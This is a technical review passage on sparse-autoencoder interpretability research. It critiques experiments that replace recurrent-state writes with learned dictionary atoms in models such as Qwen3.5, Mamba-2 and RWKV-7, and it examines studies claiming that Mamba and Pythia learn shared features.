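$$v_i\big(w_i-\beta_t(k_t^{\top}w_i)\,k_t\big)^{\top}.$$

The result still has rank 1, but its key side can change and may no longer match any atom in the dictionary. A single running value per atom is therefore exact only when the new key is perpendicular to $w_i$, which leaves the atom unchanged, or parallel to it, which only rescales the atom. Otherwise, representing the erasure would require tracking how the atom's key side changes or using additional atoms.

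## Can learned state atoms replace what the model writes?

A dictionary can reconstruct a recurrent state accurately even if none of its atoms could replace a single write. Young tests whether atoms can replace writes by removing one write, putting a learned atom in its place and measuring how much the model's prediction changes. In the smallest Qwen3.5 model and in Mamba-2, inserting an atom usually changes the prediction less than leaving the write out, but in three other models it does not.

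### The replacement test

The test uses "firings", meaning tokens at which the dictionary activates an atom. If several atoms are active, only the strongest takes part. At each firing, the model runs with four versions of the write:

1. **Original.** The layer adds its own write to the state.
2. **Atom.** The learned atom, scaled by its activation, takes the place of the write.
3. **Deletion.** The layer adds nothing.
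4. **Random atom.** A random outer product takes the place of the write. It has the same norm, which for a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Young then compares each modified prediction with the original one using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives token $j$ the probability $p_j$ and the modified model gives it $q_j$, the usual form is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

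The KL is zero if the two predictions are identical. If the original model gives two tokens 50% each and the modified one gives them 90% and 10%, the KL is about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The atom wins a firing if its KL is lower than the KL from deletion.

The paper is inconsistent about the atom's scale. Its abstract scales the atom by its activation, but other passages describe rescaling it to the norm of the model's write. A differently worded abstract by Young compares atoms with "matched-norm ablation" instead of deletion. The appendix describes the deleted write as a zero matrix of matched norm, which is impossible unless the model's write was also zero. The scale matters because matching the norm of the model's write gives the atom information that the dictionary did not supply.

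### Results in Qwen3.5-0.8B and Mamba-2

In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the atom won 4,481 of 4,851 firings (92.4%). These firings come from layers 1, 9 and 17, although one passage attributes the figure to a single head. The win rate was similar in all three layers. Atoms lost most often where deleting the write had the least effect. They lost 12.3% of the firings in the quarter with the smallest effects and 4.9% in the quarter with the largest.

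This test used eight example atoms at layer 9, head 4, most of them registers, the class that resembles the model's writes. In a more representative sample of 87 atoms from the same head, atoms won an average of 89.8% of their firings, with individual rates from 60.9% to 100%.

Head 4's results are similar to those of other heads in its layer. Across the 15 heads with firings, the atom did better between 82.6% and 93.2% of the time. In head 4, the median KL was 0.41 nats with the atom and 1.09 nats with the write deleted, a ratio of 38%. In the other heads, this ratio was between 39% and 56%.

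Young tested 100 atoms from one head of Mamba-2-370M, and they won 88.1% of 2,500 firings. The median KL was 0.97 nats for the atom, 1.62 for deletion and 2.32 for the random atom. The atoms won almost as often as in Qwen3.5-0.8B but repaired less of the damage.

### How demanding is "better than deletion"?

Deletion is the harder of the two controls to beat, since the random atom did even more damage in Mamba-2, but an atom can beat it on most firings and still be a poor substitute for the write. A KL of 0.41 nats means that, on geometric average, the modified model gives tokens drawn from the original model's prediction 34% less probability. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, inserting the atom changed the model's most likely next token on about 42% of firings for the typical register and 40% for the typical bundle, the class with little resemblance to the writes. Deletion changed it on 70% and 63%, respectively.

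The win rate also doesn't measure the size of a win. According to a figure caption, the atom's KL is close to deletion's for three example registers, and the random atom's is four to five times higher. This doesn't fit well with the much larger gap between 0.41 and 1.09 in the same head.

Nor do atoms win because they look like the write. Suppose that an atom $X$ has the same norm as the write $W$ and a cosine similarity of $c$ with it. Then

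$$\lVert W-X\rVert^2=(2-2c)\,\lVert W\rVert^2 .$$

The atom is closer to the write than an empty slot is only if $c$ exceeds 0.5, and the typical register in head 4 has a $c$ of only 0.262. Yet registers won 91.4% of their firings and bundles won 89.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Atoms with a negative cosine won 91.5% of theirs. An atom's resemblance to the write did not predict its win rate in Mamba-2 either.

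One explanation is that later computation depends on what a query reads from the state, not on the whole matrix. For a query $q$, the write $v_tk_t^{\top}$ returns $v_t(k_t^{\top}q)$, while the atom returns $a\,v_i(w_i^{\top}q)$. If $v_i$ points in the same direction as $v_t$ and the scale is right, the two outputs are identical. This can happen even if $w_i$ is perpendicular to $k_t$, which makes the cosine between the two matrices zero.

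Alternatively, atoms may contain something common to most writes, so that substituting almost any live atom would be better than deleting the write. A random matrix is a poor control for this because it does not resemble anything the layer normally stores. Better controls would be an atom from the same dictionary that is not active at that token, or the layer's average write. If these also beat deletion about 90% of the time, the result would be little evidence that the dictionary had identified what that token wrote.

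### The flat-dictionary baseline

Young also compares WriteSAE with a flat dictionary that has the same number of atoms (2,048) and the same number active per state (32), but whose atoms can be any matrix. Since these atoms usually can't serve as a rank-1 write, Young reconstructs the whole state, takes the largest outer product in that reconstruction, and rescales it to the norm of the model's write.

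On Gated DeltaNet, the two methods tie, with the flat baseline winning 91.4% of 1,851 firings and WriteSAE 91.3%. Young explains that a single direction dominates the state in this head, so both methods find it. But this weakens the case for WriteSAE in the head where the paper studies it most closely. Inserting the main direction of the accumulated state works as well as inserting a learned atom, and that direction may reflect many earlier tokens. A simpler control would use the largest outer product from the real state, without any dictionary. If it also tied, the replacement test in this head would provide no evidence that dictionary learning helps.

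On Mamba-2, WriteSAE did better than the flat baseline, winning 82.9% of 2,367 firings compared with 76.3%. This 6.6-point gap is the best evidence that write-shaped atoms are useful. WriteSAE won 88.1% in the later test with 100 atoms, but the gap comes from the earlier test, where both methods used the same firings.

### Where replacement fails

| Model and head | Firings | Atom beats deletion | Typical cosine of registers with the write |
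|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9, head 4 | 1,851 | 91.3% | 0.262 |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24, head 0 | 2,500 | 88.1% | 0.058 |
| DeltaNet-1.3B, layer 12, head 8 | 395 | 48.3% | 0.997 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, layer 12, head 8 | 600 | 48% | 0.152 |
| RWKV-7-1.5B, layer 12, head 0 | 6,591 | 45.3% | 0.180 |

In the last three rows, atoms won about half the time. They won slightly less than half on RWKV-7, where the flat baseline also failed, at 47.8%. Atoms beat deletion in Mamba-2 but not in RWKV-7, although the paper's conclusion states that they did in both. An appendix also gives a win rate above 89% across the Qwen models from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, which contradicts the 48% for the 4-billion-parameter model.

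The DeltaNet result is less informative because a single write has little effect in a state that never decays. Deleting a write changed the prediction by a median of only 0.00023 nats, so there was almost no damage for an atom to repair. Inserting the atom changed the prediction by a median of 0.00027 nats.

The failure in Qwen3.5-4B is more serious because the model uses the same kind of recurrent layer as Qwen3.5-0.8B. It failed even though its dictionary had about a quarter of the smaller model's reconstruction error in raw units ($5.6\times10^{-6}$ compared with $2.2\times10^{-5}$). Model size may not be the cause, since the test covers only one head in each model and the two heads come from different layers.

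Good reconstruction does not guarantee good replacements, partly because the training loss favours old content. The loss also penalises all entries of the reconstruction error $E=\hat S_t-S_t$ equally, regardless of which directions queries tend to read. The error changes the head's output by $Eq_t$ before normalisation and gating, so a small error in a direction that queries often read can do more harm than a large one in a direction they rarely read.

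Even within one model, lower reconstruction error does not always lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss). Rank-2 atoms reconstruct the states in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B slightly better than rank-1 atoms, but when reconstructions replaced the states of all heads in the layer, perplexity was 20.36 with rank-2 atoms and 20.35 with rank-1 atoms.

The problem extends beyond matrix states. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) notes that transformers also predict text worse when they run on SAE reconstructions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is unclear whether good reconstruction is enough to make atoms stable.

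*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a closer parallel, training SAEs on the recurrent activations of a model that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Removing SAE features changed the model's behaviour, but removing the most active ones had no greater effect than removing the same number at random. The SAE had not isolated the features that mattered most. Because the model is not a language model, the result is only suggestive for Mamba or Qwen.

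### Predicting the effect of an edit

Young also derives a formula for how adding an atom to a Gated DeltaNet state changes a token's logit. Suppose that someone adds a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the atom $v_iw_i^{\top}$ at token $t_0$. If later keys barely overlap with $w_i$, only decay shrinks this addition, so at token $t$

$$\delta S_t\approx\varepsilon\Big(\prod_{s=t_0+1}^{t}\alpha_s\Big)v_iw_i^{\top}.$$

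The query $q_t$ turns this into a change in the head's output of

$$\delta o_t\approx\varepsilon\Big(\prod_{s=t_0+1}^{t}\alpha_s\Big)(w_i^{\top}q_t)\,v_i .$$

The output always changes in the direction $v_i$, and the text determines only the size and sign of the change. To get from there to a logit, let $u$ be the token's output embedding, mapped back through the layer's output projection into the space of $v_i$. The predicted shift is

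$$\Delta\ell\approx\varepsilon\,G\,(w_i^{\top}q_t)(v_i^{\top}u),$$

where $G$ combines the decay with the effects of all later layers.

In the main Qwen3.5-0.8B head, the formula explained a median of 98% of the variance in the logit shifts ($R^2 = 0.98$) across 50 atoms and four edit sizes, with 500 prompts each. According to the main text, nothing in the formula is fitted, but Appendix A describes $G$ as a number fitted by least squares for each combination of prompt, atom and token. Appendix A also describes $G$ as independent of the token, which contradicts fitting it separately for each token.

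If the fitting worked as described, the $R^2$ of 0.98 is weak evidence for the formula. For a fixed prompt, atom and token, $w_i^{\top}q_t$ and $v_i^{\top}u$ are constants, and a fitted $G$ can compensate for any error in them as long as neither is zero. The fit then tests only how the shift varies with $\varepsilon$, so a high $R^2$ could just mean that doubling the edit doubles its effect.

The evidence is better for the sign of $w_i^{\top}q_t$, which correctly predicted the direction of the logit's change in all 10,000 trials. The formula also fits only the tokens that an edit affects most. For the token ranked fiftieth by effect, $R^2$ falls to about 0.05.

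In a harder test, Young chose an edit for each target token and predicted its effect. The edit wrote the direction $u$, scaled to length 1, into the state at one position. The target's logit rose in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between predicted and measured shifts was only 0.16. The predictions explain under 3% of the variation even after the best linear rescaling, and without rescaling their $R^2$ is −0.06. The formula is useful for choosing the direction of an edit but not for predicting how much the logit will shift in a given text. Its $R^2$ was also slightly negative in the Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B heads.

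### Editing the state during generation

Writing the formula's direction into the state at three consecutive tokens, at three times the norm of the model's own write, raised the share of continuations containing the target token from 8.3% to 25.0%. The entire gain came from one of the four groups of target tokens, those the model had initially ranked between 100 and 1,000. The share in that group rose from 33.3% to 100%, while it stayed at zero in the other three.

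In one experiment, deleting the model's write wherever a particular atom fired lowered the probability of that atom's preferred token by a median of 11%. But the token typically ranked about 68,000th before the deletion, so it had almost no chance of appearing either way. In another experiment, adding the atom at positions where it did not fire had no significant effect.

The other experiment changed the text that Qwen3.5-4B generated. Young amplified the ten atoms in each head of layer 9 that were most specific to sentence boundaries. Across 40 prompts, the average number of line breaks in 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2 at five times the atoms' normal activity. At ten times it was 13.4, compared with 19.0 for random atoms at that strength. Young chose the five-times setting after seeing the results, though its effect remains significant after correcting for the number of strengths tested.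 It is also unclear where the dictionary came from. The paper describes it as transferred from the smaller model without retraining, but the layer has 32 heads in the larger model and 16 in the smaller one.

A similar edit did not work at layer 12, head 8, where replacement had also failed. Amplifying the atoms most specific to proper nouns barely changed the share of capitalised words, from 8.6% to 8.5%.

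### Does the rank of the write explain the differences?

Young attributes the differences between architectures to the form of their writes. The paper describes Gated DeltaNet's write as rank-1, RWKV-7's as rank-2 and Mamba-2's as diagonal. It groups gated linear attention (GLA), another recurrent architecture, with Mamba-2. The registers' resemblance to the writes falls in this order, but the replacement rates do not. Mamba-2 does nearly as well as Gated DeltaNet, while RWKV-7 fails.

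The descriptions of Mamba-2 and GLA also conflict with those architectures' own papers. In Mamba-2 as Dao and Gu define it, only the decay is diagonal, and the write is an outer product. The size of the state confirms this. The Mamba-2 head that Young studies has a 128-by-64 state, and its flat dictionary takes all 8,192 entries as input, but a diagonal write could change at most 64 of them.

GLA's gate likewise acts only on the old state. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), who introduced the architecture in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, give an update that in the notation used here is

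$$S_t=G_t\odot S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top},$$

where $G_t$ is now a matrix of decay factors. The write is again rank-1. So is DeltaNet's, as Yang and colleagues show in their paper on Gated DeltaNet.

The rank-2 label for RWKV-7 fits only the combined effect of writing and erasing, since the write alone is rank-1. *SANE* (2026), which uses RWKV-7 for its experiments, also treats the two as separate rank-1 terms. In Gated DeltaNet, erasure and writing use the same key, so with $\alpha_t=1$ the total change is

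$$S_t-S_{t-1}=\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top},$$

which is still rank-1. Mamba-2 has no such erasure. Its write is rank-1 under either definition.

Write rank can't explain the results on its own. Mamba-2, DeltaNet and both Qwen models have rank-1 writes, yet replacement works in two and fails in the other two. RWKV-7's failure could come from its rank-2 changes or have the same cause as Qwen3.5-4B's. The heads also differ in layer, model size and training, and the Mamba-2 dictionaries trained for 50 passes over the data instead of 20.

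The flat-baseline results are more plausibly explained by how strongly one direction dominates the state. Rank-1 writes can build up a state with many important directions, and in such a state the largest outer product is a poor guide to the latest write. Researchers could test this explanation within Qwen3.5-0.8B, where one direction dominates much more at layer 1 than at layer 17. If it is right, WriteSAE should have a larger advantage over the flat baseline at layer 17 than at layer 1.

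The test would take little work or computing time. Young has released the code, trained dictionaries and recorded states, and estimates that one standard training configuration takes about six hours on a single H100 GPU. No independent replication or published reply has turned up.

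## Do Mamba and Pythia learn the same features?

Wang and colleagues compared their dictionaries for Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M and concluded that most features are similar in the two models. More than 55% of Pythia's features have activations that correlate above 0.7 with those of a Mamba feature, and more than 25% correlate above 0.95. But the closest matches are mostly single-token features, which two models with the same tokenizer could easily share, and the evidence for shared complex features is weaker.

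These figures come from the final version of the paper (ICLR 2025), which measures activations on SlimPajama, a large public text dataset. In the October 2024 version, Wang and colleagues used OpenWebText and reported somewhat higher numbers, with more than 30% of features matching above 0.95.

### How the matching works

Because the two models share a tokenizer, the team could run the same 1 million tokens through both and record the activation of every feature at every token. They then looked for pairs of features whose activations rise and fall together. For Pythia feature $i$, with activations $a_i$, they computed

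$$\rho_i=\max_j\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_i-\mu_i)(b_j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j},$$

where $b_j$ holds the activations of Mamba feature $j$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations over the tokens. The result is the feature's maximum pairwise Pearson correlation (MPPC). The search covers all layers of both models, so it compares 294,912 Pythia features with 589,824 Mamba features, or about 174 billion pairs.

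The correlation ignores overall scale. If the Mamba feature always fires exactly twice as strongly as the Pythia feature, the correlation is still 1. It does depend on which tokens activate each feature most. Suppose, as an invented example, that over ten tokens one feature has the strengths (4, 1, 0, …, 0) and the other (1, 4, 0, …, 0). Each has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1.45, and the average product of their strengths is 0.8. The correlation is therefore

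$$\frac{0.8-0.5^2}{1.45}=\frac{0.55}{1.45}\approx 0.38 .$$

The features activate on exactly the same tokens, but each activates most strongly on a different one. A low MPPC therefore does not prove that Mamba lacks the feature.

A Pythia feature can also have a fairly high MPPC when Mamba has no equivalent feature. Suppose Pythia has separate features for "dog" and "cat", each firing at constant strength on 1,000 of the million tokens, while Mamba has one feature that fires on all 2,000. Its correlation with either Pythia feature is about $1{,}000/\sqrt{1{,}000\times 2{,}000}\approx 0.71$. With a threshold of 0.7, both Pythia features would count as matched, although the Mamba dictionary doesn't separate the two animals. This can happen because several Pythia features can share the same best match in Mamba.

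### The main result and the chance level

| Comparison | Average MPPC |
|---|---|
| Pythia features with a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.806 |
| Pythia features with a Pythia trained from another random seed | 0.725 |
| Pythia features with Mamba features | 0.681 |
| Pythia features with a random SAE | Below 0.196 |
| Pythia neurons with Mamba neurons | 0.291 |
| Neurons, chance level | 0.078 |

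The highest of several hundred thousand correlations will be well above zero even if no features really match. To measure this effect, the team matched Pythia's features against a random SAE with the same number of features and sparsity as Mamba's. They repeated this 16 times and fitted a normal distribution to the averages. Its 99th percentile is 0.196, so chance alone can't explain an average of 0.681.

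For neurons, the team compared Pythia's MLP neurons with Mamba's activations after the SiLU function. Fewer than 15% of the neurons had an MPPC above 0.4. The average MPPC was 0.291, well above the chance level of 0.078, so neurons do match across the two models, though much less closely than features do. The October 2024 version understates this match when it describes the result as almost no similarity.

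### Why the same-architecture comparisons are needed

Two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model reach only 0.806, so much of the gap between 0.681 and 1 comes from SAE training rather than from the difference between Mamba and Pythia.

The reseeded Pythia has the same architecture as the original, but its training began from different weights and used the text in a different order. These differences lower the average by another 0.081. Switching from the reseeded Pythia to Mamba lowers it by a further 0.044, about half as much. Most of the mismatch between Mamba and Pythia would therefore probably occur between any two separately trained models, even with the same architecture.

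The team also compared the models feature by feature, subtracting each Pythia feature's MPPC with the reseeded Pythia from its MPPC with Mamba. For 90% of features, the difference was between −0.23 and 0.07. For more than 60%, it was within 0.05 of zero, and the team concludes that these features are consistently present in both architectures. That conclusion is too strong for some of them, because a feature with an MPPC of 0.15 in both comparisons also has a difference of zero but has no good match in either model.

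The gap between Mamba and the reseeded Pythia is small in all of the paper's additional experiments:

| Setting | Mamba | Reseeded Pythia | Second set of SAEs | Gap between Mamba and reseeded Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 | 0.044 |
| Half the L1 penalty | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.044 |
| Twice the L1 penalty | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 | 0.046 |
| Twice as many features | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 0.032 |
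| TopK instead of L1 | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 | 0.037 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.037 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 0.055 |

The result doesn't depend on one choice of dictionary or text. However, the first seven rows all use the same three language models, so they can't show how much the gap would vary with retraining. The last row uses other models and has the largest gap. Its second Pythia is Pythia-2.8B-v0, which may differ from the first in more than its random seed.

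### Does Mamba benefit from having more features?

Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, and so twice as many dictionaries. Each Pythia feature therefore has twice as many candidate matches in Mamba as in the reseeded Pythia. This favors Mamba and could make the measured gap of 0.044 smaller than the true one.

The experiment with larger dictionaries gives a rough estimate of this advantage. Doubling the number of features in every dictionary raised the average for Mamba by 0.020 and for the reseeded Pythia by 0.008. The estimate is rough because the doubling also changed the Pythia features being matched. If doubling only the Mamba features has a similar effect, the gap with equal numbers of features would be about 0.06. The paper doesn't repeat the search with every second Mamba layer, which would test this directly.

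Matching each Mamba feature against Pythia's features removes the advantage of having more candidates, since Pythia has only 294,912. The average in this direction is 0.74, higher than the 0.68 from Pythia to Mamba, so the overlap doesn't depend on the larger number of candidates.

The reverse average is even higher than the averages between the two Pythia models, which are 0.72 in one direction and 0.71 in the other. This doesn't show that Mamba resembles Pythia more than a second Pythia does, because the reverse search averages over Mamba's features. Wang and colleagues explain that a larger share of these are simple features from early layers, which tend to match well. An average MPPC depends on the mixture of features in a dictionary as well as the similarity of the models, so the fairest comparisons use the same set of features on one side.

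### Simple features match best

The team inspected matched pairs by hand and found that those with a correlation close to 1 mostly fire on individual tokens, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. More complex features usually had an MPPC between 0.3 and 0.8. The paper gives four examples, with descriptions by GPT-4o:

| Pythia feature | Mamba feature | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase "more or less" | The phrase "more or less" | 0.830 |
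| "In" before a location | "In" before a time or location | 0.682 |
| Kinds of intellectual works, or parts of them | Long words related to books, videos and events | 0.355 |
| The concept of being | "Was", with the pronoun or verb before it | 0.295 |

The last example is doubtful. The paper also lists the same two feature numbers among its uninterpretable pairs, with different text samples and a correlation of 0.159, so at least one entry must be wrong.

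GPT-4o's complexity ratings show the same pattern across more of Pythia's features. A score of 1 meant a feature for a single token, such as an opening bracket, and a score of 4 meant a higher-level structure, such as return statements in computer code. Features with higher scores tended to have lower MPPCs, whether Pythia was compared with Mamba or with the reseeded Pythia. The ratings agree only weakly with human judgement, so they are better evidence for the trend than for any precise boundary.

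Wang and colleagues attribute the trend to how strongly features activate. A feature for one token may fire about equally strongly each time, so two such features correlate almost perfectly. Two features for a broad theme may agree on the theme but respond most strongly to different examples, as in the calculation that gave 0.38. If this is right, the low correlations of complex features understate how much the models share. But the features could also represent different, overlapping concepts, as the descriptions of the third pair suggest, and the correlation can't distinguish the two cases.

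Complexity is probably not the only influence on how well features match. Simple features match well across models on average, but some depend heavily on the SAE's random seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of the transformer GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if some feature there had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing. The features that almost never reappeared were often simple. Automatic explanations mentioned a "substring" for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the features that nearly always reappeared. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of two sets of SAEs on the same Pythia, the simplest features also had a lower average MPPC than those one step more complex.

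The individual directions of the unstable features in GPT-2 changed across seeds, but together they spanned a similar subspace, the set of all vectors that combinations of them can produce. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that different dictionaries often divide the same region of activation space in different ways. If this also happens between Mamba and Pythia, searching for each feature's single best match would miss some of what the models share.

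### How much does the shared tokenizer explain?

The residual stream begins with a vector for the current token, so even a Mamba model with random weights would carry the identity of each token. An SAE trained on that model would probably learn many single-token features, and these could match Pythia's almost perfectly even though the Mamba model had learned nothing about language.

The study's controls don't address the possibility that single-token features match because Mamba and Pythia share a tokenizer. The reseeded Pythia also uses that tokenizer, so its single-token features match for the same reason. The random SAE learned no features from any model, so it measures only how high the best correlation gets by chance.

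A better control would train SAEs on an untrained Mamba and match Pythia's features against the resulting features. This control is needed because SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can still produce features with plausible automatic explanations, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues. A match between two readable features is therefore not enough to show that the language models learned them.

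A check that needs less compute would correlate each Pythia feature with a variable that is 1 when a particular token occurs and 0 otherwise, and take the maximum correlation over the vocabulary. If a Pythia feature correlates at 0.97 with the word "the", a correlation of 0.97 with a Mamba feature adds almost no evidence that the models share more than a tokenizer. Features that no single token predicts would give a much better estimate of what else the models have in common.

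Mamba and Pythia both learned from the Pile, so the study can't show whether Mamba and a transformer trained on different text from each other would also learn the same features.

### Features without a match

Wang and colleagues inspected many Pythia features with an MPPC below 0.2 and found that most were uninterpretable, usually firing on text with no recognisable pattern. GPT-4o's consistency ratings also changed clearly at about this value. The 0.2 threshold is close to the chance level of 0.196, so features below it match Mamba's no better than they would match a random SAE's. The team suggests that these features may be noise from training the SAE or the language model.

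The team did not identify any feature specific to one architecture, but this is not evidence that none exist. The team acknowledges that its measure cannot distinguish a missing feature from a complex one that both models represent with different strengths, since either can produce a low correlation. The team also inspected and rated Pythia's unmatched features but not Mamba's, where a feature that exists only in Mamba would be more likely to turn up.

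### Matching depth

Matched features tend to occur at the same relative depth. The best match for a feature in Pythia's layer $l$ is most often near Mamba's layer $2l$, as expected if both models build similar features in the same order. Correlations also fall with depth, from a high in Pythia's first three layers to lower values in each later group of three. The team infers that features become more complex towards the output.

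The correspondence isn't exact in early layers. In the reverse search, features from Mamba's first seven layers mostly match features from Pythia's first three, whereas a strict two-to-one ratio would match only Mamba's first six layers to those three. Mamba seems to use a slightly larger share of its layers for simple features.

This pattern is evidence against purely accidental matches, which would not be expected to line up by depth. But it may not reflect learning. Even in an untrained model, each layer adds to the residual stream and moves it further from the original token vector, which might produce some correspondence in depth. Training SAEs on an untrained Mamba would test this too.

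### The repetition with RWKV

Wang and colleagues also matched both models with RWKV-4-169M.

| Features from | Best match in | Average MPPC |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Mamba | 0.68 |
| Mamba | Pythia | 0.74 |
| Pythia | RWKV | 0.61 |
| RWKV | Pythia | 0.49 |
| Mamba | RWKV | 0.71 |
| RWKV | Mamba | 0.55 |

All the averages are well above the chance level for Mamba, so the overlap isn't limited to one recurrent architecture. However, RWKV's features have poorer matches in the other two models than those models' features have in RWKV. Apparently, many features in the RWKV dictionaries have no close counterpart in either Pythia or Mamba.

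The poorly matched RWKV features could be ones that only RWKV learns, or they could be artefacts of poor SAEs. Because of the second possibility, Wang and colleagues don't claim that Mamba is closer to transformers than RWKV is. Training a second set of SAEs on RWKV would help decide, because if RWKV's features matched poorly between the two sets, the SAEs would be the likely cause. The paper reports neither this test nor a comparison with an RWKV model trained from a different seed.

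### Rare features

Wang and colleagues' sample of a million tokens is enough text for common features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, the features that nearly always reappeared fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and the features that almost never reappeared fired on 0.18%. At these rates, a feature would fire 4,400 or 1,800 times in a million tokens.

Much rarer features are a problem because a single coincidence can produce a high correlation. If a Pythia feature fires on two tokens in the sample and a Mamba feature fires on only one of the two, both at constant strength, their correlation is about $1/\sqrt{2}\approx 0.71$. With 589,824 Mamba features, some such coincidences are likely. The random SAE may not reproduce them, because it has the same overall sparsity as Mamba's dictionaries but not necessarily as many features that fire only once or twice.

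The paper mentions no minimum number of firings. It also doesn't explain how the averages account for features that never fire in the sample, whose correlation is undefined because their variance is zero. Matching features on half of the text and checking each match on the other half would expose most coincidental matches, since they would rarely recur.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs capture only part of what a model represents, and that the rare features SAEs miss may differ more between Mamba and Pythia.

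### Do matched features have the same effect?

Two features can fire on the same tokens but affect their models' predictions differently. For example, a feature in Pythia might help predict the next word, while its match in Mamba isn't used by later layers. MPPC can't detect this difference because it compares only which tokens the features fire on and how strongly.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features from different SAEs of the same model have similar effects, using two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained several SAEs on the same layer from different seeds and paired their features by direction. Li then removed a feature from the model's activations, separately removed its match, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size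 of the first change. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches, or when the second SAE had random directions.

Li also derives what two features need to have in common for their removal to change the edited layer in the same way. The squared difference between what they add to the layer, relative to the size of the first feature's contribution, is

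$$1+r^2-2rc\rho .$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two features' directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of their activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If $r=1$ and $\rho=0.95$, the error is about 0.20 when $c=0.95$ but 0.67 when $c=0.70$. In Li's first test, predicting a pass whenever this error was at most 0.25 gave the wrong result for no more than 1.3% of pairs. So within one model, features that add nearly the same vectors at a layer usually have the same effect on the output.

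This shortcut doesn't work across two models. MPPC is similar to $\rho$, but $c$ has no meaning because the coordinates of Mamba's residual stream don't correspond to those of Pythia's. The later layers that use the features also differ, so even features with a correlation of 0.95 may affect the models' predictions differently.

Both models assign probabilities to the same vocabulary, so researchers could directly test whether matched features have the same effect on predictions. They could remove a Pythia feature and its Mamba match on the same text and compare how the next-token probabilities change, using the reseeded Pythia as a reference. Wang and colleagues' path-patching experiments on Mamba don't test any matched pair of features.

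## Do other comparison methods find the same overlap?

Nagaraj and colleagues report an even larger overlap between Mamba and Pythia than Wang and colleagues do, but their numbers don't support the claim. Other researchers compare the relations among features, or train one dictionary on several models. They find substantial overlap between transformers, and in one case between transformers and a hybrid model. No published study appears to apply these methods to Mamba or RWKV.

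### Matching by Jaccard similarity

Nagaraj and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of English Wikipedia through Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M and recorded the tokens on which each SAE feature fired, meaning its activation was above zero. For each of the 12,288 Mamba features, they searched the 32,768 Pythia features for the one with the highest Jaccard similarity $J$, which is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one fires.

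They called a Mamba feature "aligned" if its best match scored above 0.35. By this standard, 12,285 features (99.98%) were aligned, two scored between 0.28 and 0.35, and one scored below 0.25. They concluded that the two models have "virtually identical latent geometries" for 99.98% of their mid-layer representations.

However, the best match in the study had a Jaccard similarity $J$ of only 0.41, where 1 would mean that two features always fire together. If two features fire equally often, the fraction of firings they share is $2J/(1+J)$, so the best pair would share about 58% of their firings, and a pair at the 0.35 cut-off would share about 52%. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, more than a quarter of Pythia's features correlated above 0.95 with a Mamba feature.

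Nagaraj and colleagues also chose their categories, including the cut-off for aligned features, after seeing that the scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.412. They acknowledge that the categories only describe the observed scores, and they leave a chance baseline to future work. With a cut-off of 0.42, no features would have counted as aligned.

### The missing chance baseline

Two unrelated features sometimes fire on the same token by accident. If one fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens and the other on a fraction $q$, independently of each other, their expected Jaccard similarity over a long text is about

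$$J_{\text{chance}}=\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}.$$

If both fire on 55% of tokens, this gives $0.3025/0.7975\approx 0.38$, which is above the cut-off for alignment. If both fire on 1% of tokens, it gives 0.005, so a score of 0.35 would be strong evidence of a relationship. The table shows how the meaning of a score changes with the firing rate, assuming both features fire equally often. The last two columns give the correlation between the features' on-off patterns.

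| Tokens on which each feature fires | Jaccard expected by chance | Correlation if Jaccard is 0.35 | Correlation if Jaccard is 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 55% | 0.38 | −0.07 | 0.07 |

Searching for the best match raises chance scores further. A Pythia feature that fires on every token has a Jaccard similarity of $p$ with a Mamba feature that fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens. That one Pythia feature would therefore be an "aligned" match for every Mamba feature that fires on more than 35% of tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues don't report how many different Pythia features appear among the best matches.

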